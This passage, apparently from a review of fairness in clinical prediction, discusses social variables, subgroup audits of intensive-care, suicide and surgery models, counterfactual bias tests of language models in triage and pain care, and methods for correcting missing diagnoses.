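If race stands in for poverty, language and access to care, a model could use those factors directly instead. Insurance is one candidate, although the insurance field in a health record is a poor guide to whether someone can afford a visit. The San Francisco sepsis study gives some support for using language, since adjusting for English proficiency removed more than half of the apparent excess risk of death among Asian patients. But in the colorectal cancer study, adding education, household income and insurance did not make family history equally informative for Black and White participants.

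Neighbourhood data are easier to get than individual data because a hospital needs only the patient's address. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure, do not use race but include an index of social deprivation for the patient's zip code. Coots and colleagues report that the developers found acceptable calibration for Black adults. A separate analysis predicted that switching from the previous equations to PREVENT would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults. This isn't necessarily harmful, because the previous equations overestimated risk in every racial group. PREVENT also uses newer data and covers more outcomes, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the deprivation index alone.

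A neighbourhood average is much less informative about a patient than the same fact about that patient. In the first worked case, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients live in a poor district where 30% are uninsured, and the other 700 live in areas where 10% are uninsured. A model that knows the district but not the patient's insurance would predict a risk of 13% in the poor district and 11% elsewhere, although the real risks in both places are 20% for uninsured patients and 10% for insured patients.

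Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients*, tested both kinds of social data on 10 million people with Medicaid in 26 states and Washington, DC. Their models used six months of data to predict whether, in the next six months, a person would have an emergency visit or hospital stay that good primary care might have prevented. The researchers added inputs in stages and compared logistic regression with boosted decision trees, the method used in the Mayo readmission model.

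| Inputs | AUROC: logistic regression | AUROC: boosted trees | Sensitivity: boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics (including race), diagnoses, care and drugs | 0.699 | 0.717 | 3.6% |
| Adding the person's use of care over time | 0.754 | 0.783 | 8.3% |
| Adding social and environmental conditions in the county | 0.755 | 0.793 | 10.7% |
| Adding individual social data | 0.757 | 0.795 | 11.3% |

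Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which added counts of a person's acute visits, hospital days and prescriptions, and whether visits and prescriptions were rising or falling. County data, such as air pollution and health care resources, helped the boosted trees a little and the logistic regression hardly at all, possibly because a county's conditions affect some illnesses more than others, and trees can find such combinations without a researcher specifying them. Even the best model missed almost nine in ten of the people who later had a preventable visit, although about 81% of those it flagged did have one.

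Patel and colleagues found that individual social data added almost nothing. They used enrolment files as well as claims, which gave them fields for income, household size, citizenship and whether a person spoke English. But the English field was blank for 85% of people in the source files, and income and household size were each blank for 46%, so the small gain is weak evidence about how useful complete information on language and income would be.

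Any change in racial gaps is also hard to attribute to the social data. The standard model, which predicted costs, had lower sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients, and Patel and colleagues report that their best model reversed this. But the two models differed in their label, method and record of past care as well as their social data. Predicting preventable visits instead of costs could explain much of the change, given how much the choice of label mattered in the Obermeyer study.

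The rule from the second worked case also applies to social variables. The label in the Medicaid study is a recorded visit, so a noncitizen who needs care but stays away out of fear gets the same label as someone who stayed well. If many noncitizens do this, a model with a complete citizenship field would predict a lower risk for noncitizens, and an outreach programme that relied on the model would contact fewer of them.

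## What tests by race, language and insurance have found

A model with carefully chosen inputs can still work better for some groups than for others, so researchers test finished models on each group separately. The results vary a good deal between models, and some of the largest errors affect patients with no recorded race.

### How an audit works

An auditor runs the model on patients whose data the developers did not use for training, and calculates the AUROC and calibration for each group, as well as the sensitivity if the hospital has a threshold. Bootstrapping helps the auditor judge whether chance could explain a gap between groups. A computer draws a new sample from the same patients, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gap. It often repeats this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, researchers call the gap statistically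 significant.

A model can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. A group's AUROC measures only how well the model ranks its members against each other. Suppose a model gives every Spanish speaker half the risk it gives an equally ill English speaker. The order within each group stays the same, so the two AUROCs are equal, but a nurse who calls the patients with the highest scores will reach too few Spanish speakers. A calibration check would catch this error. A model that instead gives every Spanish speaker the group's average risk has perfect average calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't help the nurse choose among them.

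AUROC also depends on who is in the group. A mixture of 30-year-olds and 90-year-olds is usually easier to rank by risk than a group of people in their eighties. A lower AUROC for one language group may therefore reflect its members' ages or illnesses rather than a problem with their data.

### An organ-failure score in intensive care

One 2026 audit tested SOFA-2, the October 2025 update of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, by race, language and insurance. SOFA-2 rates six organ systems (brain, circulation, lungs, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. The developers of SOFA-2 tested it on more than 3 million intensive-care admissions in nine countries, but not by demographic group.

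Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, calculated SOFA-2 scores for 64,015 adults at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2008 and 2022. They used each patient's first intensive-care admission and the worst values from its first 24 hours. Of these patients, 4,596 (7.2%) died in intensive care or within six hours of leaving it. To convert SOFA-2 points into probabilities of death, the researchers fitted a logistic regression of death on the score to the whole cohort. This makes the overall calibration perfect by design, so only the groups' departures from it are informative.

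| Group | Patients | Died | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,338 | 6.0% | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Black | 5,833 | 6.0% | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 2,285 | 5.4% | 0.76 | −0.26 |
| Asian | 1,925 | 6.9% | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Other race | 2,471 | 6.2% | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unknown race | 9,163 | 14.1% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| English | 57,879 | 7.1% | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Other language | 5,789 | 7.2% | 0.73 | 0.00 |
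| Unknown language | 347 | 23.1% | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Private insurance | 18,073 | 4.7% | 0.81 | −0.42 |
| Medicaid | 9,149 | 6.1% | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Medicare | 33,789 | 8.5% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Other insurance | 3,004 | 10.7% | 0.78 | 0.55 |

No documented racial group had an AUROC significantly different from that of White patients. However, the model substantially underestimated risk for patients of unknown race, who made up 14% of the cohort but 28% of the deaths. Their calibration intercept of 0.65 means that a predicted risk of 7% corresponded to a real risk of about 13%. Fitting the regression to this large group with many deaths pushed up the predictions for everyone else, which is why most of the documented groups had slightly negative intercepts.

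Many of these patients probably have no recorded race because they were severely ill, since staff can't ask someone who arrives unconscious and dies the same day. Ellen and colleagues suggest this, and also that vulnerable groups may be less well documented. Under either explanation, the comparison between documented groups is incomplete. If 11% of the patients of unknown race were Black, the same share as among patients of known race, and they died at the same rate as the rest of the unknown group, the audit's Black group would exclude about 137 deaths, in addition to the 349 it includes.

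The AUROC was 0.73 for patients whose primary language was not English and 0.77 for English speakers (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.07 to −0.01). The gap is statistically significant, but the researchers had decided that only gaps above 0.05 might matter clinically. Average predictions were accurate for both groups.

Age could account for some of the language gap. The AUROC was 0.85 in patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 in those aged 75 and over, a far larger difference than any between languages or documented races. The researchers did not adjust the language comparison for age. They suggest that poorer documentation across a language barrier, social factors or differences in care may also contribute.

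Missing data are another possible cause. Like SOFA-2's developers, Ellen and colleagues gave a missing component a score of 0, which means normal organ function. The liver score depends on bilirubin, which was missing for 58% of patients, so a score of 0 often meant that nobody had measured it. The ranking would get worse if doctors omitted the bilirubin test more often for sick patients who can't describe their symptoms. The lactate study at the same hospital makes this explanation less likely, because it found almost no difference in testing by English proficiency, but that finding may not apply to bilirubin.

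### Earlier intensive-care scores

Racial differences were clearer in older scores. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) covered about 167,000 admissions, some from a database of 208 US hospitals and the rest from Beth Israel Deaconess. In the 208 hospitals, APACHE IVa, which predicts death from 142 patient variables, had an AUROC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, so by that measure it worked about equally well for both groups.

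APACHE IVa was less well calibrated for Black patients than for White patients. For every 100 deaths it predicted in each group, 67 occurred among Black patients and 76 among White patients. A simpler score, OASIS, overpredicted deaths in Boston by much more for Black and Hispanic patients than for White and Asian patients. Similarly, Black patients died less often than White patients at several levels of the original SOFA score.

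During the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines in New York and Michigan proposed a SOFA score of 12 as a possible cutoff for admitting patients to intensive care or keeping them there. A score that exaggerates Black patients' risk of death could have led hospitals to deny some of them a bed. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that long-standing illness may be one cause of the exaggeration. If a patient's creatinine is always high, the score overstates how much new damage a high reading on admission represents.

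SOFA-2 did not show this extra overprediction for Black patients. Its revised thresholds may have helped, but the two studies also cover different years and use different outcomes. Sarkar and colleagues counted all deaths in hospital. They also excluded patients of unknown ethnicity, whom the SOFA-2 audit kept as a group.

### Medicaid and private insurance

Differences by insurance are harder to interpret than differences by race because insurance depends so much on age. In the SOFA-2 audit, the AUROC was 0.73 for Medicare and 0.81 for private insurance, a gap that Ellen and colleagues attribute mainly to Medicare patients being older. Comparing Medicaid with private insurance avoids much of this problem, since most people with either are under 65. The AUROC for Medicaid was 0.82, almost the same as for private insurance.

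An earlier audit, *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022), tested a public benchmark model that predicts death in hospital from 17 kinds of measurement in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model's developers had trained it on older records from the same Boston hospital. The model was distinctly worse at ranking Medicaid patients by risk than at ranking privately insured patients, although the two groups had similar death rates in the test data (8.5% and 8.3%).

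The researchers then applied the model unchanged to 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford, in California, and found no meaningful gap between insurance groups. When they retrained it on Stanford's own data, the disadvantage for Medicaid patients reappeared. Rankings were worse for Black patients than for White patients in all three tests.

Part of the disagreement with SOFA-2 may be chance. The older Boston database has 1,813 Medicaid stays with about 190 deaths, and the test used only some of those stays, while the SOFA-2 audit has 559 Medicaid deaths. The tools also differ, since SOFA-2 applies fixed rules to six organ systems and the benchmark model learned its rules from data in which most patients had Medicare or private insurance. Retraining restored the gap, which suggests something in the local data or the training process produces it, but the retrained model's test set was small.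 Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that models work worse for Medicaid patients.

Neither study reports uninsured patients separately. In the SOFA-2 audit, any uninsured patients were presumably in the "other" group, whose risk the model underpredicted considerably. That group may mix several kinds of payer, so its result is weak evidence about uninsured people.

### Suicide models and their re-tests

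Suicide prediction models have shown much larger racial gaps. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, used data from 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits to seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. They built a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which visits would be followed by a suicide within 90 days. They trained both models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The inputs included diagnoses, prescriptions, past care and answers to a depression questionnaire.

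The logistic regression's AUROC was 0.828 for White patients, 0.640 for patients with no recorded race and 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A health system that followed up the tenth of visits with the highest predicted risk would include 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, 27.5% among patients with no recorded race and 10.0% among Black patients. Choosing a tenth of all visits at random would do about as well for Black patients. The random forest had similar gaps. Both models performed well for Hispanic and Asian patients.

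These estimates are based on very few suicides in the smaller groups. In the full data set, 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide, and only about half of those visits would have been in the test data. One person could also account for several visits. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity among Black patients runs from 0% to 23%. Even 23% is far below the figure for White patients, so the models almost certainly missed a larger share of suicides among Black patients, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

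As in intensive care, patients whose race was not recorded had the worst outcomes, with a suicide rate of 5.71 per 10,000 visits, compared with 2.65 for White patients.

Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists possible causes of the inequity, including poor access to mental health care, missed diagnoses and suicides recorded as accidents. It also says that health systems were not using these two models. The model Kaiser Permanente uses in Washington state predicts suicide attempts, and an audit found no racial disparities in its performance.

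*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, supports that distinction. It used 25.8 million visits to the same seven health systems. An existing logistic regression predicted suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, with AUROCs between 0.830 and 0.861 across the groups whose race or ethnicity was known. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so these estimates are fairly precise.

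The study could not settle the question for suicide deaths. The researchers did not calculate confidence intervals for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native, or Pacific Islander patients because too few had died. By a rough calculation from the published rates, at most about ten of the visits Black patients made to mental health specialists in the test data preceded a suicide.

Researchers can also test models in a health system that mainly serves one of the smaller groups. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on about 331,600 visits by 13,761 adults at an Indian Health Service site in the southwestern US. Of these adults, 94% were American Indian or Alaska Native. The White Mountain Apache Tribe approved the study, and its own surveillance system supplied the data on suicide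 deaths.

| | AUROC for attempts within 90 days | AUROC for deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Health Research Network model | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92) |
| Vanderbilt University model | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) |
| Existing screening | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 0.48 |

The better model came from the network that funded the Coley study, although it was a version for primary care. Its developers had tested it on data in which only 1.1% of visits were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so a small share of the data doesn't necessarily mean a model will fail in that group. The figures for deaths are much weaker evidence than those for attempts, because only 18 of the people who died had a suitable visit in the preceding 90 days.

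The better model was not clearly more efficient than the site's existing screening. If staff set it to find 35% of attempts, they would evaluate about 50 flagged visits for each one that preceded an attempt, compared with 39 for the screening. However, staff could lower the model's threshold to find more attempts, which they could not do with the screening.

*Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* tested a model on about 2.1 million visits, 899 of which were followed by a suicide within 90 days. The model had an AUROC of 0.823 and performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. The weak results of the Coley models therefore do not apply to every suicide model, but nobody has shown with enough data that a model for deaths after outpatient visits works well for Black patients.

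### Spine surgery in Norway

An audit can find a consistent error that its authors consider too small to matter. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes models meant to help surgeons and patients decide on back surgery. The models were built with national registry data on 18,377 operations for slipped discs and 24,540 for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. They use 22 facts known before the operation, which do not include native language, to predict how disabled the patient will be a year later, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

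The predictions missed the actual score by an average of 11 to 12 points, some too high and some too low. These errors nearly cancelled out only for native speakers of Norwegian, whose average errors were 1.3 points for slipped discs and 0.3 for stenosis. For other patients, the models underestimated improvement by an average of 1.9 points after slipped-disc surgery and 4.3 points after stenosis surgery.

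Joakimsen and colleagues call the models fair because these differences are smaller than the questionnaire's measurement error, about 6 points. This is a weak argument because measurement error makes some patients' scores too high and others' too low, so it mostly averages out over a large group. An average error of 4.3 points remains after that averaging, and it is almost a third of the 14-point improvement that the researchers count as a success for stenosis. If surgeons used the predictions to choose patients, some non-native speakers who would benefit might not get an operation.

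The error could be larger for people who speak little Norwegian. The registry excludes patients who can't give consent because of a language barrier, so the non-native speakers in the study probably speak Norwegian better than those who were excluded. The outcome also comes from a questionnaire, and the study can't show whether native and non-native speakers with the same disability answer it the same way.

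### Changing one phrase in a patient's case

Researchers can test large language models, which read and write text, in a different way. They give the model the same patient's case twice, changing only the stated race, language or insurance, and check whether the answer changes. Age and illness are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a different answer.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. The models rated each child's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers then added one phrase at a time, such as one mentioning a need for an interpreter, and compared the new rating with the original. The researchers instructed the models to ignore such information.

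The table shows how often a phrase changed the rating given by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, before and after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

| Added phrase | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | After training: less urgent | After training: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
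| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

Even adding "English" changed 19% of the original model's ratings, so much of the change came from adding any phrase at all, and the useful comparison is between phrases. The original model rated children as more urgent when an interpreter was mentioned, and it rated those described as commercially insured as less urgent than those described as uninsured. Neither pattern puts the disadvantaged group at greater risk of a long wait, but both show that the model used information it should have ignored.

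Further training reduced these effects. Aljohani and colleagues also added medical facts to check that the trained model had not learned to ignore all added text. When they wrote that a child was having a seizure, the model rated every case as more urgent. Larger models and those more specialized for medicine were not reliably better. One version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed its rating for 72% of added demographic phrases.

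A model can also change its answer when the question stays the same, because many language models choose their words partly at random. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this "noise floor" in November 2026. One model changed its answer about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs of runs with an identical prompt, and in 19.3% of pairs when the patient's stated race or sex also differed. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is weaker evidence of bias than the 19.3% would seem to be on its own.

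The study's larger experiment tested 17 models, some with several settings. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to prescribe opioids in six cases written by the researchers and 50 written by a clinician. Across versions of the cases, the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions stated these traits and others only suggested them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, almost all differences in rated pain were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. The few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients.

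The results for opioids were less precise, and the study did not test insurance or language. Answers varied much more between models than between patients. For the same White man, the share of answers that recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model.

The names used in a test can produce false findings. One model appeared to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, "Greg Baker". The difference almost disappeared when the comparison was "Todd Walsh". If the test had used only one name per group, with "Greg Baker" for White men, the difference would have looked like an effect of race.

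Other tests have found bias. Aljohani and colleagues cite a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases in which the models' recommendations changed with race, income and housing for no medical reason. Young and Matthews cite a triage study that found harmful changes for homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but none for race, language or insurance. Whether a test finds bias seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording, so a hospital would need to test the version it plans to use.

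Changing a phrase shows only whether that phrase affects the answer. SOFA-2 would pass any such test because race, language and insurance are not among its inputs, yet it ranked speakers of other languages less accurately. If a patient's note is short because nobody called an interpreter, changing "Spanish" to "English" does not restore the missing symptoms. The test also does not show which answer is correct. The trained triage model learned from nurses' ratings, so if the nurses underrated some children, it could repeat their mistakes even when the added phrases did not change its answers.

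A model's answer can change with a patient's race without being wrong. Adding race to the colorectal cancer screening model made its predictions more accurate for Black patients. In triage, there is much less reason for race or insurance to change the answer, because the model already has the medical facts.

### Patients and combinations that audits miss

Small groups limit the precision of nearly all these audits. If a model finds half of 300 suicides in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 44% to 56%. With 30 suicides, it is about 32% to 68%. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was zero in some tests, but one test set had only one Black patient with a recorded attempt, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%.

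Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving small groups out. Sarkar and colleagues dropped Native American patients, of whom there were about 1,000 in the two databases. They excluded 43,322 admissions in all, some of them because ethnicity was missing or unknown. Patients of unknown race had the highest death rates of any racial category in both the SOFA-2 and suicide results. This suggests that leaving them out of an audit is risky, because it can make a model look better calibrated than it is.

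Audits also tend to examine one characteristic at a time, which can hide errors that affect people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, a model could overpredict risk by two percentage points for uninsured English speakers and insured Spanish speakers, and underpredict it by two points for insured English speakers and uninsured Spanish speakers. If the four groups are the same size, the errors cancel out when an audit compares patients only by language or only by insurance. Only an audit of the combinations would find that uninsured Spanish speakers get predictions that are too low.

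Such an audit needs a lot of data. In the SOFA-2 cohort, 9.0% of patients had a primary language other than English and 4.7% had "other" insurance. If the two were unrelated, about 270 patients would be in both groups, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them would have died. Dividing them further by race would leave too few in each group to analyse. The triage study added only one phrase at a time, so it did not test combinations either.

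Finally, equal accuracy means little if the outcome is recorded wrongly in one group. Records of deaths in intensive care are fairly reliable, but a suicide attempt enters the record only if the person gets care and someone codes it correctly. Suppose 100 people in a group attempt suicide and a model flags 50 of them beforehand. If hospitals miss 20 of the attempts at random, the model will have flagged about 40 of the 80 recorded attempts, and its measured sensitivity will still be about 50%. But the missed attempts may mostly involve people who rarely see a doctor, whom the model is also less likely to flag. If the model flagged none of those 20 people, its measured sensitivity would be 50 out of 80, or 63%, instead of the true 50%.

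## Repairing labels, collecting better data and setting thresholds

Repairs do the most good when they start with the label, because a harmful model can pass an audit that relies on a faulty one. Recalibrating a model or moving its threshold is quicker, but both depend on the recorded outcome being correct.

### Choosing a label closer to need

Replacing the label is the easiest repair if the records already contain a better one. In the Obermeyer study, training the model to predict active chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of the patients with the highest scores, without new data. But a count of conditions still depends on diagnoses. Measurements such as blood pressure or long-term blood sugar don't require a diagnosis, but they exist only for people who came in and were tested.

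Outcomes recorded outside the hospital are safer to use as labels. A cancer registry collects cases from many hospitals, so it matters less where a patient went for treatment, although the registry still misses tumours that no doctor has found. The best labels come from studies that test every participant, such as the national health survey that supplied the diabetes example in the dispute over race adjustment, but few hospitals have comparable data.

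In their 2022 checklist, Wang and colleagues ask separately whether a label is a suitable stand-in for need and whether it has the same meaning and quality in every group. A label can meet one criterion but not the other. Hospitals record deaths on the ward reliably for everyone, but those deaths are a poor guide to who needs a nurse's phone call. Blood sugar is a much better guide, but only for patients who have a test result on record.

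A label also has to be something the inputs can reveal. Schubert and colleagues, whose heart models ranked untested patients worse than chance, got much better results with narrower labels. They trained a separate model for each type of heart disease, using electrocardiograms (ECGs) from about 17,000 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries examined. They then applied the models unchanged to the untested American emergency patients.

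| Label used in training | AUROC for cardiac events within 30 days, untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina (poor blood flow without detectable heart damage) | 0.310 |
| Either type of heart attack by ECG pattern, or unstable angina | 0.517 |

Unstable angina can leave the ECG normal, so doctors often diagnose it from symptoms that aren't in the model's data. Adding it to the label made the combined model almost useless. But a hospital using a model trained only on heart attacks would need another way to find angina. If angina made up a larger share of heart disease in one racial group, the narrower label would serve that group worse.

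### Estimating illness in untested patients

When no better label exists, the simplest response is to keep group membership out of the model, so that it can't learn that one group has fewer recorded diagnoses. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested how much missing diagnoses matter in medical images. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the altered data and ten on the correct data, and tested all twenty on correct data. Accuracy did not fall significantly when group membership was hard to infer from the images, but the under-diagnosed group's results got worse when it was easy to infer. Health records that include language, insurance and address may reveal a lot about group membership.

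Three recent methods instead try to estimate which undiagnosed patients are ill. Each adds an assumption, because the records alone are consistent with almost any answer.

**Using a known disease rate.** Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, model the decision to test as well as the illness:

risk score = weighted sum of recorded factors + U

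chance of illness = L(risk score)

chance of a test = L(a × risk score + weighted sum of other influences on testing)

L converts a score into a probability, as in logistic regression. U stands for whatever the doctor noticed but nobody recorded, such as how much pain the patient was in. The program searches for weights that fit the tests and results on file.

Many different weights would fit the data, so the researchers also use the overall rate of the disease and the outside knowledge that some recorded facts about a patient affect testing only through the patient's risk. Height, for example, might have no separate effect on whether a doctor tests for cancer.

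They applied the method to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large research cohort. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies that about 1% of the untested women had cancer. They let race, deprivation, genetic risk and age affect testing separately from cancer risk, since any of these might influence who gets a mammogram.

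On simulated data, both pieces of knowledge generally made the estimates more precise and accurate. In the real data, 6.0% of the tested women in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't. When the researchers left out the known disease rate, the model's risk estimates wrongly fell again as women approached 45. The model also estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the groups were too small to be sure of a difference.

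A missing insurance field would be a serious problem for this method. U raises the chances of both illness and testing, whereas being uninsured tends to raise the chance of illness and lower the chance of testing. The model could therefore treat an uninsured woman's missing test as evidence that her doctor saw little cause for concern. A correct national disease rate would keep the overall average right, but the estimates could still be too high for some groups and too low for others. A rate based on diagnoses would be too low if doctors miss many cases.

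**Filling in results and retraining.** *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) uses a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model.

1. Train an illness model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of a test, using group membership as well as the other inputs.
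3. Keep the real result for every tested patient and fill in the illness model's estimate for everyone else.
4. Retrain the illness model on the completed data, with a penalty that depends on the chance of a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

For each patient, step 4 minimises

loss(Q, p) + Q × loss(recorded label, p × t)

where p is the predicted risk, Q is the real or filled-in result, t is the chance of a test, and the loss measures how far a prediction is from a label. An untested patient has a recorded label of 0. The second term pulls that patient's prediction down strongly if similar patients usually get a test, and hardly at all if they rarely do. The absence of a diagnosis therefore counts for less in an under-tested group.

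The method assumes that among patients who are alike on the model's other inputs, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. It also can't learn about the kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other even though that group was half as likely to be ill. The usual approach of counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method. Training only on tested patients gave a slightly higher median, 0.815, but was less dependable, with a worst result of 0.623 compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest median difference in ranking performance between the groups. Every method left large differences when testing was very rare, while training only on tested patients was good enough when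 testing was common.

The second experiment used real records from 5,301 Black and White intensive-care patients. About 90% had a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as correct, then hid some of them according to invented rules for who got tested. The method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, though one of those ranked patients worse than chance. The experiment tested whether the method could correct for a known, artificial bias, which is easier than correcting for doctors' actual testing decisions.

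If insurance is missing from the record, the central assumption fails. Uninsured patients may be both sicker and less often tested than insured patients with the same inputs. The illness model is trained on tested patients, most of them insured, so it would underestimate the risk for uninsured patients.

**Using the stage at diagnosis.** Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use a different clue, the stage at which disease is diagnosed. If one group's kidney disease is usually advanced by the time doctors find it, that group probably had too few early tests. In their hidden Markov model, a patient at each time step is healthy, in an early stage or in a late stage, and can only stay the same or get worse. The patient's state is hidden unless they have a test.

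The program estimates how fast people fall ill, how fast they get worse and how often each group has tests. For each undiagnosed person in an under-tested group, it then calculates the chance that doctors would have found the disease if they had tested that person as often as people in a well-monitored group. It uses these chances to relabel some people as ill and leaves existing diagnoses unchanged. An ordinary risk model then trains on the new labels.

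Late diagnosis can result from infrequent testing or from a disease that worsens quickly. To separate the two, the researchers assume that the disease worsens at the same speed in every group, that people with late-stage disease get tested equally often in every group, and that tests are never wrong.

In 200 simulations of 50,000 patients, people with early disease in the smaller group were half as likely to be tested at each step. In that group, 34% more cases occurred than a standard model predicted. The correction reduced this excess to about 1%. Leaving group membership out of the standard model barely helped, reducing the excess only to 30%. The group's real risk was also about 28% higher than that of other patients with the same inputs, and the model could no longer use that information.

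The correction worked less well when its assumptions were false. When tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the excess was 20%, compared with 33% for the standard model. When the disease worsened faster in the under-tested group, the corrected model predicted too many cases instead of too few.

The researchers then studied chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Among people without diabetes, there were 55% more cases than a standard model predicted, and the correction reduced this excess to 1%. But the hidden Markov model had itself added many of those cases, which partly explains the close match. More reassuringly, the estimated time from early to late disease, about four years, agrees with other research. The study is also weak evidence about race, because the odds of having a urine test were 1.49 times as high for non-White participants as for White participants at the same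 stage of disease.

UK patients don't pay to see a doctor. In the United States, an uninsured patient might avoid seeing one even with advanced disease, and untreated disease might worsen faster. Either would violate the method's assumptions. If the records didn't include insurance status, the program would also assign uninsured patients the average testing rate of their group and correct their labels too little.

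In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting tested patients worked only when it included the hidden reason for testing. The AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 without that information and 0.638 with it. A hospital that doesn't know which patients were uninsured could face the same problem.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

A hospital that can't measure a factor can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Suppose an audit finds that 12% of Black patients and 8% of White patients with the same predicted risk return to hospital, a ratio of 1.5. The hospital suspects insurance, which it didn't record. If uninsured patients have k times the risk of insured patients, insurance alone would produce a ratio of

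(1 + u₁(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + u₀(k − 1))

where u₁ and u₀ are the uninsured shares of Black and White patients. Suppose a local survey puts these at 40% and 10%. If being uninsured doubles the risk, the ratio is 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27, which explains only part of the gap. The risk would have to triple to explain all of it. If other research suggests that tripling is implausible, the hospital should look for another cause as well.

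Missing outcomes need a separate calculation. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, work out how filled-in labels distort a comparison between groups. Their examples come from decisions such as lending, but the arithmetic also applies to medical tests:

measured gap = true gap + (m₁e₁ − m₀e₀)

Here m is the share of each group without a real result, and e is the average error of the predictions used in place of the missing results. Suppose the measured rate of illness is the same in both groups, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are untested. If the predictions for untested patients are five percentage points too low in both groups, the true rate is still one point higher in group 1, because more of its patients are untested. If the predictions are too low only in group 1, the true gap is three points.

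These calculations are most useful for deciding whether a gap could plausibly disappear and whether better data are worth the expense. They can't determine which assumption is right.

### Collecting what the record lacks

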